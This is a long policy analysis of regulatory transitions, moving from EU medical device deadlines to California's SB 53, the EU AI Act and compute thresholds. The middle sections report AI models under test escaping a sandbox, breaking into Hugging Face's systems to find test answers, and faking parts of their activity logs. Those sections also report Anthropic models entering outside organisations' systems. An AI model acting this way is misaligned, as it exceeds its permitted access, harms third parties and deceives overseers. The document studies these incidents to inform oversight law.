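In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for most others, this time with conditions. A manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by that September, and could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. These intermediate dates improved on the first transition, when a manufacturer could do nothing for years and still keep its right to sell.

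Firms that complied early gained little. They had paid for new clinical studies and certification, while competitors kept selling under old certificates for up to four and a half more years. The new certificates also last no more than five years, so a firm that got one in 2020 had to renew it by 2025, perhaps three years before a slower competitor needed its first. The early firms' one real advantage was that they could improve their devices without giving up an old certificate. A company that updates its software every few months would value that more than a maker of surgical screws.

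The next time the EU sets a deadline for devices, a sensible manufacturer may well wait to see whether the EU extends it. That would leave even fewer firms ready by the deadline and make another extension more likely.

### Why the dates slipped

| Law | What was late | Original date | Later date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Proof that older drugs work | October 1964 | Review 98% complete by 1984; five proceedings still open | FDA's backlog, extra time for manufacturers, hearings and lawsuits |
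| Drug Supply Chain Security Act, 2013 | Electronic tracing of packages | November 2023 | May 2025 to November 2026, depending on the company | Unfinished data connections |
| Clinical Trials Regulation, 2014 | The whole regulation | May 2016 at the earliest | January 2022 | Unfinished portal |
| Medical Device Regulation, 2017 | Rules for new devices | May 2020 | May 2021 | The pandemic |
| Medical Device Regulation, 2017 | Rules for older devices | May 2024 | December 2027 or December 2028 | Too few notified bodies and late applications |

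Changes in the products caused almost none of these delays. In three of the cases, the law depended on a portal, a data network or a supply of qualified testers that did not yet exist on the necessary scale, and legislators underestimated how long it would take to build. DESI differed slightly because the expert panels finished in three years and the delay came afterwards, when FDA had to act against companies that could resist.

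Industry pressure mattered most in that case. Manufacturers gained years of sales through lawsuits and hearing requests, and the agency was lenient even when nobody had objected. For devices and package tracing, companies lobbied for extensions, but the shortages they warned about were plausible, and health ministers shared the concern about devices. Lobbying explains very little of the delay to the Clinical Trials Regulation, because the companies that run trials had wanted the single application. Lobbying and real unreadiness are hard to separate completely, because a company that expects an extension prepares less, which then becomes an argument for extending.

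The rules were still relevant when they took effect. FDA still judges new drugs by the 1962 standard of well-controlled studies. Congress required electronic tracing in 2013 but did not prescribe a technology. That let companies try blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, in FDA pilot projects six years later, and they mostly settled on a more conventional format. Patients still benefit when countries assess a clinical trial together.

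Some details did become outdated. The Clinical Trials Regulation has no specific rules for decentralised trials, in which patients take part largely from home and which became much more common during the pandemic. The gap was small enough for European regulators to address without a new law, in a recommendation paper published in December 2022, less than a year after the regulation began to apply.

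These cases therefore support critics of long transitions less than the length of the delays suggests. Patients lost protection because the rules came late, and hardly at all because the rules described the wrong technology. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because of a similar problem, missing standards and authorities. Legislators can check well before the deadline whether anyone is building what is missing, for instance by counting designated testing bodies. For medical devices, that count was already worrying in 2019.

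### Where the medicines analogy fails

The medical rules went out of date slowly, partly because medicines, like the chemicals under REACH, change little. FDA approves a particular formulation for particular uses, and a company that wants to change either generally has to go back to the agency. Even a review as slow as DESI can therefore produce useful findings.

After releasing an AI model, developers may retrain it, connect it to new tools or change the instructions it receives with each request. Other companies then build products on it. The Academy's panels had a list of 16,000 approved uses to examine, but nobody could draw up such a list for a general-purpose model. A drug has far fewer possible uses than a model that can write software and answer medical questions, even though doctors do prescribe drugs for uses that FDA has not approved.

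Medical software is a closer comparison, and regulators have started to adapt to it. In December 2022 Congress allowed FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider planned a change and the original assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification.

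This works best for software with a narrow task, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan, because testers know what a correct answer looks like. A general-purpose model's new abilities are hard to predict. A regulator could still approve the developer's method of testing each version, but that would provide less assurance than approving the changes themselves.

Regulators of such products have to rely more on what they learn after release, and FDA's experience here is discouraging. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* argues that the agency increasingly approves drugs on early evidence and leaves later studies to confirm the benefit, yet has not moved enough staff and money to following up on those studies. Company fees help fund FDA's reviews, and the agency has concentrated on making those reviews faster. An AI regulator that put most of its effort into checking documents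 at release could end up with the same imbalance, and AI products would change far more than drugs do in the meantime.

Enforcing a deadline also has different consequences for medical devices and AI models. A device without a certificate has to leave the market, which is why the EU extended its deadlines in 2023. Under the American frontier laws, a developer needs no approval before release, and if it publishes its safety framework late, it faces a fine but does not have to withdraw its model. Legislators have less reason to extend such a deadline, since enforcing it would not leave a hospital without equipment.

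That does not hold for AI inside medical devices, which both sets of rules cover. The AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, and notified bodies may have to check them when they certify a device. The last extended deadline for older devices is 31 December 2028, so the same organisations could have to handle both sets of work within five months.

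## What the first frontier AI laws covered and missed

The medical rules came late but mostly still suited the products when they took effect. Critics of AI laws describe the reverse problem, laws that take effect on time but are already outdated. Two laws now provide some evidence on this. By December 2026, California's SB 53 had applied for eleven months and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models for sixteen. In summer 2026, AI models that developers were still testing broke into other organisations' computer systems, and neither law clearly required the developers to tell a regulator. The speed of AI progress explains only part of this gap.

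### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. The models found a way out and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a research model used only internally and comparable in scale to the company's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol.

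Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it before anyone knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). According to its technical report, summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

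Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, described them to California legislators on 10 August, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). An outside firm that ran the tests had left the environment connected to the internet, so these models had not broken out of it. Meta disclosed a similar incident.

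### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53's 15-day reporting duty covers only what the law calls a "critical safety incident". Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the August hearing that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold". He could have meant either the compute threshold that defines a frontier model or the level of harm that makes an event a critical safety incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, listed both together in her questions, but they are separate parts of the law, and changing one would not fix the other.

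The definition of a frontier model was probably not the obstacle. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its compute threshold to unreleased models too, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above that threshold. If OpenAI's research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, it was very likely above the threshold, although scale and training compute are not quite the same.

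The definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It has four categories.

| Event | What else the statute requires | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far below this, as far as anyone has reported |
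| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, later found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. There is therefore a reasonable argument that the fourth category applied, if the behaviour also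 showed a "material" increase in catastrophic risk, though the statute does not define how large an increase that is. Snow gave his view more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings.

The Anthropic cases were further from the definition, since Guru described neither deception nor injury. She also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with non-frontier models. A lower compute threshold could have brought that model under the law, but the intrusion would still not have been reportable.

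SB 53 therefore covered the model in the OpenAI case but, at least on the state's reading, did not cover what happened. The law had already applied for more than six months, so the failure was in its content rather than its timing.

In their 2025 findings, legislators had already named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks. They still set a high threshold for reporting, and according to KQED, Governor Newsom signed the bill only after its sponsors had softened it to overcome industry opposition. The legislators also found that incident reporting helps to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which suggests that they expected most incidents to happen after release.

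That choice mattered more as AI improved. Guru told the hearing that two years earlier, Anthropic's models had scored close to zero on its cybersecurity tests. A rule that excluded break-ins without injuries or enormous losses would have missed very little in 2024, when hardly any model could break into a system. By the summer of 2026, it missed every incident that the three companies had disclosed. Legislators already knew enough in 2025 to set a lower threshold, so the definition is better described as too narrow than as outdated.

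A lower threshold for reporting might have helped. If SB 53 had required a report whenever a frontier model escaped its developer's controls, the 15-day reporting period would have started in late May and ended by mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because SB 53 gives the state no power to halt a test. But OpenAI would have had to explain the escapes to an outsider before its on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue.

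### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it. He told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it gave the state several ways to act. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

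Nobody can test what a vetoed bill would have done, and Wiener was running for Congress when he made the claim. His supporters' argument for audits is easier to assess. METR and Redwood Research could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. The company limited them to an 18-day period that began on 26 June, a month after its own staff had noticed the first escapes. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An auditor with a legal mandate would have been better able to refuse such terms.

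A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable up to a point, since a small office that receives a report of every minor test failure may overlook the serious ones. Ziosi and colleagues consider how to sort incident reports one of the main design choices California still faces, but they also think the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

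Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a yearly review but limits its recommendations to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review's recommendations don't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which turned out to be the part of the law that mattered most. Legislators can still amend that definition without a scheduled review.

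On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which the company defined as behaviour that could get past another organisation's defences and put its confidential data at risk. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

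The proposal would extend the law to the stage at which the July incident happened, but its wording closely follows that one incident. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. If no confidential information was at risk there, the proposed definition might not cover it. This part of the proposal also requires developers to watch for incidents but not to report them to the state, so legislators would have to change the reporting duty as well.

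Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though the safeguards might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could reduce the disadvantage to smaller companies by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers, which SB 53 already defines by revenue.

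### AI agents under the AI Act

The July incident involved AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act rests on three unstated assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that lawmakers can divide responsibility neatly between the companies involved. These assumptions may work for conventional AI, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider them brittle for agents.

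Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to people who asked, and said it would deliver products in person. It lost money over the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 running a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*.

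An assessment before sale would probably have missed much of this, because the failures built up over weeks and depended on who was using the machine. The AI Act relies heavily on such assessments, which companies must complete before they place a high-risk system on the market. Its requirements for accuracy and robustness describe a system at that point better than they describe its behavior over a month. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's rules on human oversight suit systems built to work with little oversight.

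The Act defines an AI system as one with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents meet this definition without amendment. But most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which legislators defined by product type and by a list of eight areas of use. An agent that orders supplies or manages someone's email may fall outside the list, however autonomously it acts.

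Gardhouse and colleagues similarly observe that relatively little of the Act addresses people who use agents maliciously, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive precautions against misuse.

That analysis is a legal one, and no regulator has yet tried to apply the high-risk requirements to an agent. The postponement to December 2027 gives standards bodies some time to write tests of an agent's behaviour over longer periods, but it does not change which uses are listed as high-risk.

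### Models that stay inside the company

The timing of market placement matters even more for a model that a company never sells. The Next Web pointed out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents starts only once a provider places a model on the market, and that the main model in the July incident was never on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis published in China, makes the same argument from the Act's definitions, which exclude models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

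Other lawyers disagree. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models that companies use only internally. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may escape the duty. The difference may be that the July incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the reporting duty could apply through it. The duty could not apply in this way to an incident that involved only an unreleased model.

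Andrš considers the question especially important if AI systems begin to build their successors, since much of that work would happen inside companies. A law that applies only once a model is placed on the market could then fail to cover the most capable models during the months when their developers know least about them.

California's SB 53 addresses internal use more clearly. It requires large frontier developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state a summary, normally every three months. But developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for its research model.

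### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Act also had a timing problem. The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until a year after they took effect, which was twelve days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing to provide information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

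The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Huxiu reported that more than 30 providers received one, although the Commission did not publish a full list. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

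Legal powers can cover questions that voluntary disclosure leaves out. METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to ask how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, but the AI Office had made no such agreement. If the enforcement date had been a year earlier, the office could have asked developers about internal testing before the first escapes, though it might not have thought to do so.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Companies could use that uncertainty to resist further steps. So far, the publicly known measures are requests for information, which are much milder than a fine or a restriction on sales.

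Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do next. Its unit for evaluating models had only 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a request. An OpenAI representative told the California hearing that outside specialists were helping the company examine billions of agent actions from the July incident alone. The AI Office could not do that work for several companies at once without outside help, and a longer transition would have helped only if the EU had used the time to hire.

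### Whether broad duties aged better than definitions

Defenders of flexible laws can also cite these events. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover risks from internal use, including those "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Legislators passed the law the year before the July incident, and that wording nearly describes what happened. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, whether or not the incident was reportable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI case.

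Companies can also change their practices faster than legislators can change a law. OpenAI said it had improved the isolation of its research models and expanded monitoring during training and tests. For its Astra model, it began monitoring complete records of the model's actions and reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. It is also rewriting its safety framework. Under SB 53, it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, then follow the new version.

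That flexibility lets a company update its framework by lowering its standards as easily as by raising them. KQED cites a warning from the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 would require a company to publish and justify such a change to its framework, but would not automatically stop it.

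On this evidence, broad wording aged better in that it covered new risks. California's framework duty covered models that escape their developer's control, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system covered agents. In Europe, the general duties on systemic risk gave the AI Office a basis to ask about incidents that nobody had described when negotiators agreed the rules in 2023. The narrower provisions did worse, particularly SB 53's definition of an incident and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The term "market placement" is a doubtful case until a court or the Commission settles what it means for internal models.

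It is much less certain that the broad duties changed what companies did. OpenAI already had to follow its framework in May, when its staff first noticed the escapes, but the testing continued. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When she asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, Snow said his office was working with the companies but gave no number.

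Even a broad law must define which incidents companies have to report, so that they know when the 15-day reporting period starts. Legislators can base that definition on what the model did, such as escaping its controls or entering a system without permission, and let the regulator judge the amount of harm. That would cover near misses, whereas three of SB 53's four incident categories apply only after someone has suffered harm.

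## Keeping compute thresholds up to date

SB 53 also sets a compute threshold to define which models count as frontier models. The EU uses one to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. People who want to change these thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them, even though a threshold should be the easiest part of an AI law to keep current, because legislators only have to replace one number.

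### Why legislators chose training compute

Developers have to book chips and plan a training run well in advance, so they know roughly how many operations it will use before it starts. A law with a compute threshold can therefore impose duties on a developer before anyone can test the model. The threshold also spares small companies, which cannot afford the largest runs. For years, training compute was also a fair guide to capability, because larger runs tended to produce better models.

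A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those active parameters count. A model with 450 billion active parameters that trains on 27 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³), or roughly 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a little below the threshold in the American state laws.

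That threshold, 10²⁶, comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. No model on the market had reached it at the time, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. California, New York, Illinois and the drafters of a bipartisan federal bill, the Great American AI Act, all adopted the number.

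The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations in the same year. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for either threshold. Nobody had shown that danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and two governments that looked at the same technology within a few months of each other chose figures ten times apart. The American figure was in effect a guess about how much compute would go into training the next generation of models.

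### How a fixed number drifts

Two kinds of progress make a fixed compute threshold out of date. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years those runs use gᵗ times as much as when legislators set the threshold, and more and more ordinary models exceed it. If developers also improve their methods so that each operation achieves e times as much as it did the year before, a capability that once took C operations takes C/eᵗ after t years, and capable models begin to fall below the threshold.

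xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ operations. By late November 2026, the leading models were associated with about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A tenfold rise in 21 months gives a rough estimate for g of 3.7 per year. The true rate is lower if Grok 3 was already well above 10²⁶.

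e is harder to estimate because developers seldom publish their methods. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that improvements that arrived in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If developers managed that every year, e would be 3.

| Years after legislators set the number | Largest training runs, compared with the start | Compute for a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations |
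|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.7 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 14 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 51 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

These rates illustrate the scale of the problem and are not a forecast. They may also change abruptly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The figures measure how badly each model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. More compute and better methods could both have contributed, so these results do not yield a value for e. But they suggest that a rate of progress measured up to 2025 and written into a legal formula would have been wrong within months.

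How a threshold should be updated depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover only the few most advanced models, they should multiply the threshold by g every year. If they want to cover every model that reaches a given level of danger, they should divide it by e every year. In Europe and America, supporters of each aim have cited the same technical progress to argue for opposite changes.

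Any single correction to a threshold is also temporary. At these rates, raising a threshold tenfold keeps pace with the largest training runs for 21 months, and lowering it tenfold offsets about 25 months of improvements in methods. Both periods are shorter than the AI Act's original transition for high-risk systems in regulated products.

Illinois's 10²⁶ threshold will be just over four years old when the state's framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. If e is 3, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 will by then take about a hundredth of that. The number was already 32 months old when Governor Pritzker signed the law, and the transition added only 18 months. Copying an old threshold can therefore cause more drift than allowing time to comply.

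### Distillation, inference and the number of models covered

Developers can also get a capable model without a large training run of their own. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and it gains much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 does not expressly count the operations used to produce those outputs, so a distilled model could fall below the threshold even if the larger model was far above it.

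The Center for Data Innovation lists other shortcuts, such as quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. These probably matter less under SB 53, because when a developer prunes its own frontier model, the original training run still counts towards the compute threshold.

New York's legislators anticipated the problem with distillation, and the first version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models. The March 2026 amendments removed that provision when they aligned the law with California's. The change made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it reopened the gap.

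Inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question, does not count toward the threshold, although more of it can make a model more capable. A law could not easily add inference to the total, because the amount depends on how customers use the model. Adding it would also give up the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that developers can estimate the total when training starts.

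Some capable models fall below the compute threshold, but the number above it keeps growing. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the research organisation Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so the count would nearly double every year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's lower threshold in the following months.

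Two hundred covered models would mean fewer than two hundred regulated companies, since a large developer may release several a year. Even so, the Center for Data Innovation reasonably objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will end up covering hundreds. Developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk would pay for audits and reports, and regulators would have less time for those that do.

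### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave direct evidence that capable models were already falling below the American threshold. He said that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute the company used, and that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some considerably fewer, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. In his original post, which Nesov quotes in the LessWrong thread, McCandlish wrote that these models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

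McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to backslashN. SB 53 counts those stages too, so his comparison with the legal threshold is broadly fair. Nesov suspects that Anthropic sometimes continues training an older model instead of starting again. Under the statute, the older model's compute would then count towards the total, but it is not clear whether McCandlish's figure includes it.

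Nesov's own estimates show how far off an informed outsider could be. He had guessed that the Opus 4 family of Claude models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. By the rule of thumb above, that is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold. After the disclosure, he revised his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10²⁵. These two changes were fairly modest, but they lowered his estimate from well above the threshold to below it, where the law would not cover the models.

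Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53 despite the disclosure. One model that took more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, both did. But the transparency report requirement applies to each model separately, so SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a report for a model below that threshold, however capable it was.

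Analysts' overestimate of Anthropic's training compute also casts doubt on projections of how many models will cross each threshold. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so anyone counting models above 10²⁶ FLOP has to rely on outside estimates. If analysts have also overestimated other companies' compute, then Epoch's projection is too high, and the threshold covers fewer models than legislators think.

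McCandlish concluded that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He wanted regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. By this reasoning, e will rise, and a threshold that only moves up will miss more and more models.

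He also blamed the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That is hard to confirm, because McCandlish said Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, and SB 53's narrow definition of an incident would have been an obstacle to covering it whatever the model's size. Still, his disclosure makes it riskier to assume that a prominent model is above 10²⁶.

Anthropic benefits from the claim because it first sold shares to the public in November, and investors like to hear that a company trains its models more efficiently than its rivals. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figure hurt Anthropic competitively. The statement also helps regulators and somewhat inconveniences the company, because it weakens any argument that a threshold of 10²⁶ is low enough.

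### The EU's review

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, without reopening the law, and the Act requires it to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. EU governments began pressing it to use this power before the duties on general-purpose models applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to handle the question separately from its wider simplification of digital rules.

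Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and wanted a mechanism for rebutting it. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption of systemic risk, so these experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier mechanism.

By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had asked it to. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market, and pointed out that enforcement would start in August with a threshold based on technology from two and a half years earlier. In late August, a month after the July amendment entered into force, the Center for Data Innovation still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold.

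This failure differs from those in chemicals and medicines, where officials lacked staff, data or testing bodies. The Commission had the legal power to change the threshold, at least two large member states wanted it to act, and replacing a number takes little administrative work. However, the right threshold was not obvious. Raising it would have suited companies such as France's Mistral, but it would also have removed the presumption of systemic risk from models that better methods had made more capable.

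McCandlish's disclosure makes the Commission's hesitation to raise the threshold look wiser than it did at the time. If the Commission had raised it tenfold in 2025, to match the American laws, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below it. The Commission could still have designated those models, but it would have had to make a case for each. The lower European threshold, which critics described as outdated, probably covers many of the models that the American one misses.

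The 10²⁵ threshold may still be too low. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, so the office may not be able to examine tens of models above the threshold. A provider of an unremarkable model can rebut the presumption, but it has to prepare evidence, which the office then has to assess. If the Commission keeps the threshold low, it needs a quick way to exempt models that are plainly behind the frontier, or officials will spend their time on them.

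### California's yearly review

California's legislators twice considered letting an official change the threshold, but neither attempt created that power. SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from January 2027, subject to a board's approval, according to the California Legislature's summary. Under the text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the old definition would have stayed in force if the agency missed that first deadline. This was a sensible precaution, because a late regulation would not have left the law without a definition.

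An early version of SB 53 would similarly have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature. The department therefore cannot change the threshold itself, even if it finds that the threshold is wrong.

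The California Department of Technology sets out what it must take into account when it reviews the law's definitions of frontier models and developers:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a duty to match a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
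- how simple that is to determine
- whether somebody other than the developer can verify it

Compute does well on the third and fourth points, since a developer knows its own plans and needs only one figure. It does badly on the last. Nesov's revised estimates show that even a technically knowledgeable outsider could not tell whether a model was above the threshold. Legislators could fix this without changing the threshold by requiring developers to report their training compute to the state in confidence, so that California would not have to wait for a company to volunteer the information.

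The duty to match federal law could greatly affect California's threshold. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act with its threshold of 10²⁶, the department would have a strong reason to keep California's threshold unchanged. If Congress chose a lower threshold, the department would have to recommend adopting it, unless it conflicted with SB 53's purposes.

The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of 7 August 2026. The department considered only outside comments received before 1 June, so commenters could not mention the July incident or McCandlish's disclosure. The department must assess recent evidence, however, and can still take both into account.

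Even if the report is prompt, the law will change slowly. Legislators would have to introduce and pass a bill in 2027, and California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. A threshold based on comments from the spring of 2026 would apply from January 2028, 19 months later. If e is 3, developers would need only about a sixth of the compute for the same capability by then. Legislators could shorten the delay with an urgency bill, which takes effect at once but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

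California may make broader changes to its AI rules before the review is complete. In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies. It also recommended independent testing at every stage of development and authority for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The state's Attorney General and a state senator have also introduced a bill with AI "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

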